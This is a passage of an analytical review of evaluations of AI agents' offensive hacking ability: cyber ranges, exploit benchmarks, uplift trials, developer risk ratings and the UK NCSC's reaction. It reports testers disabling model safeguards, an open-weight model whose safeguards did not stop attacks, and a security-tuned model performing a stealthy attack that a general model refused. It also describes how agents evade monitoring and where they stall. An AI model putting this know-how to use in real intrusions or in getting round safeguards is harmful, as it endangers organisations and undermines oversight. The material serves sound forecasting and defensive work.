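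The headline figures need some adjustment. Luo and colleagues counted a server as compromised if any of three attempts worked. If the attempts on each server were independent, the best model's success rate for a single attempt was between 33% and 69%. The 300 servers also contained only 30 different flaws, each repeated on ten servers, so the results are weaker evidence about new flaws than a sample of 300 would suggest. But the newest models in the study date from December 2025, and current models would probably score higher.

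The agents also had a standard security toolkit that includes ready-made exploits for many known flaws. Gemini 3 Pro Preview found and successfully used the toolkit's exploit for a flaw that became public after the model's training data ended. Luo and colleagues describe such flaws as unknown from the model's perspective, but this test measures only whether an agent can choose the right tool for a known flaw, which is much easier than discovering a zero-day. That skill is still relevant to real attacks, since many organisations are slow to install updates.

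Finding a flaw can be harder for an agent than exploiting it. *Decoupling Reconnaissance and Exploitation* (2026) describes a test that measured the two skills separately, using five open-source agents and 50 website flaws. When the agents had accurate information about the flaws, they could exploit up to 90% of them. When they had to find the flaws themselves, they found only about 50%, mainly because they misread the disorganised output of their own scans. A benchmark that supplies the flaw, such as ExploitBench, would not detect this difficulty.

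### People with chatbots and agents by themselves

Two studies from RAND, an American research institute, used the same challenges, first on people and then on agents. The first, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), reports a randomised trial that AISI commissioned to measure uplift. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 participants of varying skill attempted three attack chains, which covered network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting flaws. Half could use chatbots, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

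Chatbot access mostly made no statistically significant difference to whether people completed the chains. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. On the easiest chain, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for technical participants. Novices benefited mostly on the first few questions, a benefit that Aguirre and colleagues describe as help with getting started, in skills or motivation. A trial of this size, divided further by skill level, could easily miss a moderate effect, so the result is weak evidence that the chatbots were useless. The models also refused some queries from half of the participants with access.

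The second study got a very different result within months. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running on the Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. The agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. Human participants had been allowed eight hours.

Despite the title, the researchers ran the agent themselves instead of holding a second trial with novices. They gave it simple instructions that required no real security knowledge, and inferred that anyone able to install Claude Code could do the same. That seems plausible, but an actual novice might give worse instructions or fail to notice when the agent was stuck. The researchers also occasionally had to deal with processes that had stopped responding, so the runs don't quite meet a strict definition of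 end-to-end autonomy. The comparison with the chatbots doesn't separate the effect of using newer models from the effect of letting the AI act directly instead of through a person.

The most useful lesson for forecasters is that the first result was obsolete by the time RAND published it in May. It came from an uplift study of chatbots, which provides little evidence about agents. Sperisen and colleagues also saw one model use progress that a different model had left on a target, so testers who don't fully reset a target between runs may credit one agent with another's work.

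### Gaps in coverage and saturated suites

The table compares four of the tests by starting point and end point.

| Test | What the agent starts with | Main stages covered | Where the test ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's narrow suite | A vulnerable system | Some reconnaissance, weaponization, exploitation | A hidden string of text |
| ExploitBench | A known flaw and its fix | Weaponization, exploitation | The agent's code runs in a browser engine |
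| FrontierCyber | A real product and an objective | Reconnaissance of the product, weaponization, exploitation, sometimes delivery and installation | The objective on that product |
| Luo and colleagues | A server's address | Reconnaissance of the server, exploitation | A shell on that server |

None of these four tests requires an agent to choose a victim, deceive an employee, move through a company's network and find the valuable files among thousands. They also provide almost no evidence about whether an agent could stay unnoticed for weeks. In the pump-company example, an agent with perfect scores on all four would have shown that it could probably take over the first machine, if that machine had a suitable flaw.

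If an agent saturates a test suite by solving every task, a lack of those skills, at that level of difficulty, is unlikely to be what stops it in an intrusion. But a perfect score gives only a minimum for ability and is weak evidence of reliability. Thirty successes in thirty attempts are statistically compatible with a true failure rate of nearly 10%. Such a failure rate matters far more in an operation with dozens of steps than in a single puzzle, where the attacker can start again.

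Irregular's *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations* points out that real operations also require an attacker to chain many different tasks, whereas a CTF presents one problem at a time. Astra had perfect scores in two of the three Atomic Challenge categories, but averaged 59% on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's set of ten multi-stage operations.

Test suites can also saturate very fast. Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* reports that models scored near zero on its hard individual tasks until mid-2025 and reached roughly 60% by late autumn. A forecaster who used the low scores as evidence that full intrusions were many years away would have had to revise that forecast within months.

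Low scores on separate skills can also mislead because an intrusion may not need the skill being tested. In an evaluation by CAISI and AISI, Kimi K3 never reached the top outcome on ExploitBench, but it completed an entire 32-step attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. That network was weakly defended, and an attacker who can exploit a company's known, unfixed flaws does not need to defeat one of the best-protected programs in the world.

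## Tests on simulated networks with a planted route

The network Kimi K3 took over in one of ten attempts is The Last Ones, a cyber range AISI built to test whether models can combine separate skills into one long attack. It has about 20 machines in four subnets, with restricted connections between the subnets. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it, and AISI estimates a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

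The agent starts with a foothold. In the pump-company example, it would begin where the attacker explores the network from an employee's computer. The range has a planted route to the objective, but it has no active defender, no defensive software and no penalty for actions that would set off alerts.

AISI therefore concludes only that a model completing the range can attack at least small, weakly defended company networks once it has access. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a later range with stronger controls and no planted route.

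### Results on The Last Ones

AISI allowed every model in the table up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and tested Kimi K3 jointly with CAISI.

| Model | Results published | Average steps (of 32) | Completed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May 2026 | – | 6 of 10 |
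| GPT-5.5 | May 2026 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

Mythos Preview was the first model to finish. According to CAISI, four publicly released closed-weight models had finished by the time of the Kimi K3 assessment, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven of their ten attempts. The most capable US models averaged 28.5 steps.

A forecaster can't infer the chance of a complete attack from the average number of steps completed, because runs by the same model vary widely. Mythos Preview's three complete runs in April account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed, so its other seven runs averaged about 18. Kimi K3's nine unfinished runs averaged about 15. Opus 4.6 completed almost as many steps on average as Kimi K3 but never finished the attack.

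Ten attempts are also too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true rate from about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with a rate from about 26% to 88%. If the two versions of Mythos Preview were equally good, about a quarter of such comparisons would still show a gap of three or more successes. The newer version also completed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which the earlier one had failed, and this is better evidence of a real improvement. AISI points out that large gains can come from a later version of the same model. A forecaster who tracks only the release dates of new models would miss these gains.

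### The effect of the token budget

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens, which is twelve times AISI's usual limit for narrow tasks. At 10 million tokens, every model AISI had tested, including Mythos Preview, would have failed every attempt.

AISI found that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in line with the time a skilled person would need, both on its narrow tasks and on a set of software engineering tasks. An agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour-long task and billions for a week's work. A fixed token budget therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and a full intrusion is among the longest tasks anyone tests.

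How an attacker divides the tokens also matters, because repeated attempts raise the chance of success only if each one is long enough to succeed. Ten attempts of 10 million tokens use as many tokens as one attempt of 100 million, but on The Last Ones they would have completed no attacks.

Until late 2025, larger token budgets made little difference because models lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that models released since November 2025 could make good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as evaluators typically allowed. Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones at 100 million tokens, and AISI expects that it would have got further with more.

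A larger token budget can also go to waste if the agent has already made a mistake it can't recover from. AISI and Irregular suggest tracking the cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost should fall when the first attempts succeed, then rise once the extra tokens only prolong attempts that will fail.

Money is unlikely to be much of an obstacle at this scale. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an attempt with 100 million tokens costs roughly $85 with Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 never finished the attack, but a hypothetical model with the same running cost that finished three times in ten would cost about $280 per completed attack. Twenty hours of an expert's time would cost far more.

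### Cooling Tower and the causes of a stall

Cooling Tower simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial site, focusing on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. When AISI first tested Mythos Preview on it in April, the model could not complete the attack. From that result alone, a reader might have concluded that industrial systems were the bottleneck, and that attacks on factories or power stations were further off than attacks on offices.

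The model had got stuck in the ordinary office IT part of the range. AISI warned at the time that the result did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. By May, the newer version had completed the whole range in three of ten attempts, so a forecast that treated industrial control as a long-term barrier would have been wrong within weeks.

The same mistake is possible in any test with sequential stages. Only runs that reach a late stage provide evidence about it, so a score of zero on a stage that no run reached is missing data. Evaluators could fill the gap by starting some runs further along the chain, but those runs would begin from a position the agent had not reached on its own.

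Even when an agent reaches a stage and stops there, the cause may be unclear. On The Last Ones, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens on average than any other model, and it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 before it stalled. AISI says such a record doesn't show whether a model lacks the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to keep planning and acting over a long attack.

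The two explanations lead to different forecasts. If GLM-5.2 lacked one skill, a better tool or a little more training might get it past step 11 and possibly much further. If it was bad at sustaining a long attack, help with one step would only get it a few steps further. But developers are working hard to improve models' long-term planning for commercial reasons, so that weakness could disappear without anyone working on hacking.

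### The open-weight gap on long attacks

The evidence that open-weight models lag further behind on simulated networks than on narrow tasks comes from AISI's tests of two models. AISI gave GLM-5.2, which came out in June 2026, 70 narrow tasks with five attempts at each. It did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell below Sonnet 4.5 on The Last Ones. Opus 4.5 was five months older than V4-Pro. Sonnet 4.5 was seven months older and had not been among the most capable models for hacking.

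Developers of open-weight models may have caught up faster on individual skills than on sustained work, but AISI has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks, so this is uncertain. AISI also cautioned that the four-to-seven-month estimate did not predict how soon open-weight models would match the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April.

In July, Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps, close to the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, a model five months older. It also completed the range once in ten attempts, just over three months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the first model to complete it. The gap is therefore about five months if a forecaster compares typical runs, and just over three if they compare first successes. First successes matter more for judging when an attack becomes possible, but Kimi K3 could easily have failed all ten attempts.

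TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released Kimi K3's weights. Anyone with enough computing power can therefore now run a model that has completed The Last Ones. CAISI and AISI had to switch off the safeguards around the US models, but they found that Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks.

### More networks and more attack chains

All of these results come from two ranges, and a model may happen to suit one of them. Liu, Dai and colleagues (2026) built eight ranges, with 156 machines in total, for *AgentCyberRange*. Only 43 machines lie on a route the agent needs to follow, and the other 113 are decoys. The agent starts with only the address of an entry point, so it has to break in before it can explore. Some of the networks have antivirus software, or a simulated defender that reacts to suspicious activity.

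Liu and colleagues tested six combinations of model and scaffold, three times each. They scored agents by the machines they compromised, so an agent could get a reasonable score without finishing any network. GPT-5.5 averaged 31.7%, while the other five averaged between about 6% and 15%. If a target counts as solved when any of the three attempts succeeded, GPT-5.5's score rises to 43.9%.

The best agents took over almost everything on some networks but never got beyond the entry point on others. GPT-5.5 had completed The Last Ones in three of ten attempts, but a forecaster could not have inferred from this how it would do on a different network. Its results also varied between attempts on the same network. After failing to break into one machine using a ready-made exploit, it succeeded in another attempt by writing its own.

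Many failures came from poor choices about where to look. Agents spent much of their effort on machines with no exploitable weakness, where an experienced human would have moved on. In one network, they broke into the company's internal wiki but did not search it systematically for the passwords and information they needed to continue. PentestGPT-V2, an agent designed for security testing, failed on the same problem. In another network, GPT-5.5 compromised machines in three successive segments but never obtained the credentials it needed for the last one.

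The scores probably understate what the agents could do with more time. Liu and colleagues limited each attempt to 500 steps and two hours. Attempts with GLM-5.1 averaged 111 minutes, so the time limit must have cut many of them short. The scores also exclude 12 attempts that Claude Opus 4.7 refused to continue. The benchmark does not cover phishing, cloud accounts or the Windows domains that many companies use to manage staff accounts and permissions.

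Eight networks are still a small sample. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to build ranges automatically from real, publicly known flaws. Each attack chain passes through three vulnerable machines, and the attacking agent can reach the second and third only from the one before. The resulting benchmark, RangeBench, has 287 different chains, each placed in four networks of different sizes, for a total of 1,148 ranges.

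Jiang and colleagues gave each model one attempt at every range, with a limit of 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, the agent knew which services to attack, which known flaws they had and any passwords it needed, but had no ready-made exploits.

| Model | Compromised the first machine | Compromised all three | Share of successful break-ins that led to a complete attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 75.5% |
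| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 53.0% |

Between a quarter and almost half of the runs that got in therefore failed later. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap". It arises because a run has to succeed three times in a row, not because the later machines were harder to break into. Once Kimi K3 reached a later machine, it got past it about 87% of the time, compared with 74% for the first machine. Real intrusions often have many more than three steps.

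The amount of information mattered much more than the number of machines. When Kimi K3 knew only the entry address and the objective, it completed 15.4% of the ranges. A map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and the list of services, flaws and passwords raised it to 55.7%. The other three models followed the same pattern. Liu and colleagues also found that a map helped little, whereas details of the weaknesses raised GPT-5.5's score from 31.7% to 46.3%. In earlier tests on single websites, finding a flaw was also harder than exploiting it. These results extend that conclusion to networks, although a model that knows the name of a public flaw may also remember how to exploit it.

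Increasing the network from about 7 visible machines to about 50 lowered the success rate by roughly ten percentage points for every model and raised the median number of actions by 51% to 74%. Larger networks therefore made the agents do much more work but seldom caused them to fail. A real company may have thousands of machines, far more than Jiang and colleagues tested.

RangeBench's main strength is its size. Even if the four versions of each chain count as a single test, chance would shift the overall success rate by no more than about six percentage points in either direction, compared with about thirty for ten attempts on a single network.

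But the result is precise only for networks where the chain is a straight line of three known flaws and there is no active defender. Jiang and colleagues also kept a range only if an agent with full instructions could complete it, which removed 692 of the 1,840 candidates. The planted route therefore always works, but the selection may favour chains that suit AI agents. This benchmark counts refusals as failures and AgentCyberRange does not, so their scores are not directly comparable.

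### Operations with several possible paths

A straight chain gives an agent few chances to choose the wrong strategy. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* describes scenarios modelled on real incidents, in which several paths may lead towards the objective and others lead nowhere. The scenarios run in newly built networks with monitoring tools that react to the attacker. Some scenarios also include simulated employees whom the agent may need to deceive, a part of the attack chain that the other tests here leave out. Irregular keeps the scenarios private to avoid contamination.

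Irregular reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in order, choose between branches or correct their own errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scored high on Irregular's Atomic Challenges in network attacks and exploitation but averaged only 27% on CyScenarioBench. Difficulty with chaining tasks may not explain the whole gap, since the model was much weaker at evasion and some scenarios have monitoring.

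GPT-6 Astra averaged 59%, more than double Sol's average, although the two models were almost equal at evasion, so better evasion is unlikely to explain the improvement. Astra may be better at planning and recovery, or it may have technical skills that the small challenges were too easy to reveal. According to Irregular, it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios, including one that no OpenAI model had solved before.

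There are only ten scenarios, and outsiders can't check how difficult they are. Irregular also ran the Astra evaluation with OpenAI, which developed both models. Irregular acknowledges that its measurements of how errors build up over a long operation are still coarse, so the scores are better evidence that chaining has improved than of what caused the improvement.

### Stage-by-stage scores and the scaffold

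*The Offensive Frontier* (2026), an index published by the consulting firm Booz Allen, shows how far models get along an attack chain with seven stages: reconnaissance, initial access, foothold, credential access, privilege escalation, lateral movement and the final objective, administrator control of a company network. The firm tested 18 models, both with and without a stolen employee login, and used network logs and intrusion-detection sensors to verify what each model did. The table gives the furthest stage the index lists for each model.

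| Furthest stage | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Final objective | 4 |
| Lateral movement | 4 |
| Credential access | 2 |
| Foothold | 1 |
| Initial access | 6 |
| None | 1 |

Claude Mythos was the only model to complete the chain without a login. When it had a login, it gained administrator control in every attempt. Most of the other models appear to have a clear bottleneck, either soon after breaking in or just before the final objective.

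This reading is doubtful because a scaffold greatly improved one model's result. In the main tests, models issued commands one at a time without supporting software. Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th and is listed as reaching only initial access, but it rivalled Mythos when Booz Allen gave it an attack scaffold. Its earlier result therefore reflected the limits of the test set-up as much as those of the model, and the same could be true of other models in the table. Booz Allen had not tested the Chinese or open-weight models with optimised scaffolds.

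On ExploitBench, by contrast, the choice of model mattered much more than the scaffold. This may be because a scaffold helps an agent remember what it has found and recover from errors, which matters more in a long intrusion than in work on one flaw. AISI also uses a simple scaffold, and says that doing so understates what models can do. But when AISI and Irregular gave different models the same type of scaffold, the newer models made better use of large budgets, so a scaffold can't fully replace a model's own ability.

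Refusals also make the stage scores harder to interpret. When Booz Allen asked for a stealthy attack, OpenAI's general model refused, but a version tuned for cybersecurity carried out the task.

Booz Allen has a commercial interest in these findings, because it published the index alongside a product for disrupting autonomous attacks. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* notes this and also points out a contradiction in the report, which says that all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine unknown flaw, but also that Mythos understood the flaw well enough to exploit it. GLM-5.2 reached the final objective in the index and Kimi K3 did not, although Kimi K3 did better on both The Last Ones and RangeBench. The order of models below the leader may therefore reflect the particular network and set-up.

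Booz Allen has since issued an edition that includes tests of newer models and replaces some of the original rankings. In the first edition, it estimated that most models would be able to complete the whole chain within six months. Its experiment with Sonnet 5 suggests that some of them could do this with only a better scaffold.

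## Tests on hardened networks

After Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in April 2026, AISI built a series of harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The hardest so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no planted attack route. On 1 December, AISI announced that two OpenAI models had solved it in every run they completed.

### The Zero Energy network

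Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the range is meant to test whether models can find and exploit an attack path in a company network whose design has been through threat modelling and a security review. Zorz reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) that SpecterOps, an American security company, helped AISI build the range and that NCSC helped review its design.

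Unlike AgentCyberRange, the network includes Windows domains, with separate environments for corporate work, system management and research. Its protections include single sign-on, a dedicated workstation for the most powerful administrator accounts, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and security software on the machines.

Each model started on a computer connected to the network but had no network login details. It had to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain and prove this by recovering a secret belonging to the domain's main administrator account. AISI gave the models no guidance beyond this objective.

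### Results

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6 Astra also started a twelfth run, which an unrelated infrastructure fault cut short.

Many headlines used a different figure, the 5 hours and 18 minutes that GPT-6.2 Astra took in its fastest run, which cost about $50 (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026). The median run took almost three times as long. Some coverage also compared the five hours with the five months that AISI needed to design, build and secure the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that this compares building a test with passing it, so it doesn't show how much faster the model is than a human attacker.

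The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, less than the 100 million that AISI allowed on The Last Ones. Because every run succeeded, the cost of an attempt is roughly the cost of a success. Both Astra models have perfect scores, so they differ only in time and cost, and GPT-6.2 Astra needed less than half as much of each.

Twelve successes in twelve runs are statistically compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%. The bigger uncertainty is that all twelve runs used the same network. They show that GPT-6.2 Astra can break into this network reliably, but not what share of similar networks it could break into. On AgentCyberRange, the best agents' results varied widely from one network to another.

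The contrast with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July, may also exaggerate the difference between the models. If an attack depends on one or two difficult discoveries, a small difference in ability can separate a model that always fails from one that always succeeds. Thesis9 reports that AISI thinks Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't quantify the difference, so results on the two ranges can't be used to calculate a rate of progress.

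"We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote when he posted the results. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. If the five months of building ended shortly before then, the work began around June, before even GPT-5.6 Sol was available. A range can therefore be out of date by the time it is ready, even if its designers set the right difficulty for the models they knew.

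### Original research by the models

AISI was struck by the two Astra models' methods as well as their scores. CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI as saying that they "autonomously conducted original and experimental security research". When the models met a well-protected service, they formed hypotheses about it and designed experiments to test them. They also combined findings from different systems and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour in its earlier ranges.

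The behaviour matters because much of the earlier evidence concerns known methods. The agents that Luo and colleagues tested, for example, mostly had to choose the right ready-made exploit for a known flaw. A company can protect itself fairly well against such an attacker by fixing known flaws promptly, but it has less protection against one that studies the company's systems until it finds something new.

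The absence of this behaviour from earlier ranges is weaker evidence, though, because models there could follow a planted route and had little reason to do original research. The new behaviour may therefore partly reflect the new test, but GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on the same network suggest that the models have changed as well.

### Conditions that favoured the models

The limit that most directly affected the attack chain was a router that AISI had misconfigured, which let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing machines. The models still had no login details, but AISI treats this start as "assumed compromise", roughly equivalent to granting a foothold. Zero Energy therefore doesn't show that the models could have got in from outside, which is a substantial part of the work. On RangeBench, Kimi K3 failed more often at the first machine than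 at the later ones it reached.

AISI also turned off a group of Windows security features that a careful company might use, including one that protects stored login details, because they didn't work well in the simulation. The systems had no security updates from September 2026 or later, so they were at least ten weeks behind when AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra. Many real organisations are further behind than that, but both gaps limit how far the network can be called "hardened".

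The size and type of the network are harder to weigh. Zero Energy is smaller than most corporate networks and runs entirely on the company's own machines. AISI says this is unusual now that most organisations rely on cloud services to manage identities and security, which the test does not cover. Zero Energy also has no real users and none of the forgotten old systems that build up in a real company. A larger network would give an attacker more to search through, which lowered success rates somewhat on RangeBench, but old systems and careless users would also give the attacker more ways in. Zero Energy could therefore be either easier or harder to attack than a typical network.

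The model had to recover one named secret, so it did not have to decide which files matter, as a spy looking for valuable research would. This narrow objective affects the last part of the chain more than the middle, because administrative control of a domain is very valuable to almost any intruder and would usually give access to much of the domain's data.

AISI also disabled the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't reflect what an ordinary customer would experience. According to Thesis9, OpenAI told *The Guardian* that AISI had tested a pre-release version, and that it then released GPT-6.2 Astra with tighter safeguards for higher-risk security work. A more permissive version is available only to approved security users, whom OpenAI continues to monitor. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says it also trained that model to refuse a broader range of requests from users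 it has flagged as potentially high risk. A typical run takes hours, and an attacker would have to keep getting around these measures throughout.

The most serious limitation is the lack of a security team. The network's machines had automated protection, but no person or AI system investigated or responded to alerts, so the models had unlimited time to experiment. Original research involves many failed attempts, and some of these would probably raise alarms on a live network. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted nearly two days, which would give a competent security team plenty of time to notice. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run was short enough to fit into a single night, so a company whose security staff work only office hours might not respond until it was over.

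### A minimum for ability

AISI nevertheless believes, with good reason, that the models can probably do more than its test revealed. Better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human steering the agent could all improve the results, and AISI gave the models no internet access. When a model solves a range every time, the results also can't show the limit of its ability.

This claim is about ability, however, not success rates. The perfect score is not a minimum for how often the models would succeed against a real company, because the lack of a security team and the misconfigured router both made success more likely. A forecaster could reasonably conclude that GPT-6.2 Astra can carry out harder attacks than this one, but would fail at least once in twelve attempts on a network of the same design with the router fixed and a security team on duty.

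AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A person who knew when to stop an experiment, or which files were valuable, might make up for some of the skills the test left out. That would count as uplift rather than end-to-end autonomy.

### Coverage by stage

The table compares the test with the stages of the pump-company intrusion.

| Stage | Did Zero Energy test it? |
|---|---|
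| Studying the company and its staff | No. The network had no real users, and AISI supplied the target. |
| Getting in from outside | No. The misconfiguration let the models bypass the outward-facing machines. |
| Exploring the network | Yes, on a small network |
| Gaining passwords and wider permissions | Yes, with some Windows protections turned off |
| Moving to other systems | Partly. The models could reach some internal systems from the start. |
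| Getting past automated protection | Partly. Security software was running, but nobody acted on its alerts. |
| Staying undetected by a security team | No |
| Keeping access over time | No |
| Finding valuable data and taking it out | No. The objective was administrative control. |
| Causing damage | No |

Zero Energy therefore provides strong evidence about the middle of the chain, where Guru and colleagues found that attackers used AI least. One possible explanation was that models were bad at this work, but that is now much less plausible for the best models. Zero Energy can't show what attackers are doing with the older or weaker models they can get.

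The gap at entry differs from the one at the other end of the chain because other tests provide at least some evidence about it. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found ways into several real products. Combining those results with Zero Energy does not show that an agent can complete the chain from outside the network to administrative control, because the products Irregular tested were not the ones guarding AISI's network, and no agent had to use what it learned during entry in the rest of the attack. In the next version of the range, AISI plans to measure attacks that begin outside the network separately from those that begin with a foothold.

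Taking data out may be technically easier than what the models had already done, since an administrator can open most files. But many companies look for unusual traffic at this stage, so the difficulty depends heavily on whether anyone is watching, as does the difficulty of keeping access for weeks. The three main gaps after entry are therefore likely to be related, and a test with an active defender would provide evidence about all of them.

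### Tests with active defenders

Public tests from 2026 offer little evidence of how AI agents perform on hardened networks. Some of AgentCyberRange's networks include a simulated defender, but GPT-5.5's average of 31.7% covers defended and undefended networks together, so it doesn't show how much difference the defender made.

CyScenarioBench comes closer to testing agents on a hardened network, because its monitoring tools react to the attacker. GPT-6 Astra averages 59% there, well below its perfect record on Zero Energy, and the defences may be one reason. But the scenarios also involve false leads and, in some cases, employees to deceive, so a forecaster can't attribute the gap of 41 percentage points to monitoring alone. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost equal on Irregular's separate evasion challenges, yet on Zero Energy Astra always succeeded and Sol always failed. That difference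 would be hard to explain if evasion had been essential there, so the range probably did little to test it.

AI can also defend networks. Alias Robotics' *The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense* describes a test of two AI models that applied security policies, set firewall rules and isolated threats. The company's smaller model kept attackers from their targets as often as a leading cloud model did, and finished securing the network in 3 to 5 minutes, compared with 4 to 15 for the cloud model. Alias Robotics sells the smaller model, and comparing two defenders doesn't show how often a strong attacker would get through. The times do suggest that an automated defender could finish in far less time than the hours Zero Energy took, provided it recognised the attack.

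### OpenAI's Critical ratings

OpenAI rates three models Critical for cybersecurity, the highest level in its Preparedness Framework. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI said a model at this level needs additional safeguards before release. GPT-6 Astra was the first to receive the rating, which OpenAI said in August it could not rule out and confirmed in September. OpenAI gave both GPT-6.2 models the same rating in the system card it published on 17 November. GPT-5.6 Sol is one level lower, at High.

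AISI's results fit these ratings, since the two models rated Critical solved the range and the one rated High did not. AISI goes further and says the results support the rating. The results mainly concern the second of OpenAI's two conditions, which is about carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a high-level goal. This is useful because the tests OpenAI described in September mostly concerned the first condition, which covers exploits for individual products. AISI tested only one of the GPT-6.2 models, so its result is no evidence about the other.

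Whether Zero Energy fully meets the second condition depends on the terms "novel", "end-to-end" and "hardened". "Novel" is the best supported, given the research that AISI observed. "End-to-end" is harder to defend because the test began with the equivalent of a foothold and ended before any data left the network, unless the term covers any chain between a stated start and a stated objective. "Hardened" is a matter of degree, and AISI's network followed many standard practices but lacked some protections, recent updates and a security team.

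Meta's Cyber 1 threshold would be harder to meet on this evidence because it describes a well-protected, corporate-scale network, while Zero Energy was small and had older updates. The same twelve successes could therefore justify one company's highest rating but not another's.

The result is compatible with Irregular's finding in September that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Irregular mostly tested single products, which their vendors may have spent years securing. A network contains many products, along with the connections and permissions between them, and an attacker needs only one workable path through it. A model could therefore fail against a company's best-protected product and still take over the company's network.

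### NCSC's response

NCSC, the UK government body that advises organisations on cyber security, responded the same day. NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), by Peter Haigh, says the progress of frontier models "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". It calls the result "a significant step up in cyber capability", according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

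*OpenAI五小时攻破最难“黑客考题* (陈, 2026), from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that Haigh thinks it possible, and even likely, that the newest models could breach some UK organisations' networks, given the level of security NCSC usually sees. His judgement goes beyond AISI's, since AISI says the test can't show whether a model would avoid detection on a live network. His view is still plausible, because many organisations have weaker defences than Zero Energy and some have nobody watching for attacks.

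The NCSC advises organisations to redo risk assessments made in 2025 or earlier, disconnect systems that don't need the internet, fix flaws within hours and retire old systems they can no longer maintain. Haigh acknowledges that only the urgency of this advice is new.

Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, was to warn on 3 November of a possible unprecedented rise in incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". He attributed the risk to old weaknesses that attackers could now find and exploit on a much larger scale. On 24 November, NCSC described a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September but said that none of the weaknesses involved were "new or novel" (Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A week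 later, AISI published evidence of two models doing original research in a test. These statements are compatible because NCSC was describing the attacks that organisations were reporting, many of which used cheap open models, whereas AISI tested the best models available with their safeguards off.

NCSC expects that open-weight models will probably have similar hacking abilities in 2027, because AISI found that they are usually four to six months behind the leading models. Counted from GPT-6 Astra's announcement in September, that lag would end between January and March. This date is uncertain because the lag on long attacks has varied a lot between open-weight models. If an open-weight model could solve Zero Energy, one of the test's limits would no longer matter, since anyone running the model on their own computers could remove its safeguards.

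## Intrusions by AI agents on real systems

AI agents have also broken into real organisations, where a security team may be watching and nobody has deliberately created an attack path. Few of these intrusions have enough published detail to show which stages the agent completed. The table compares three that do.

| | Espionage campaign | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
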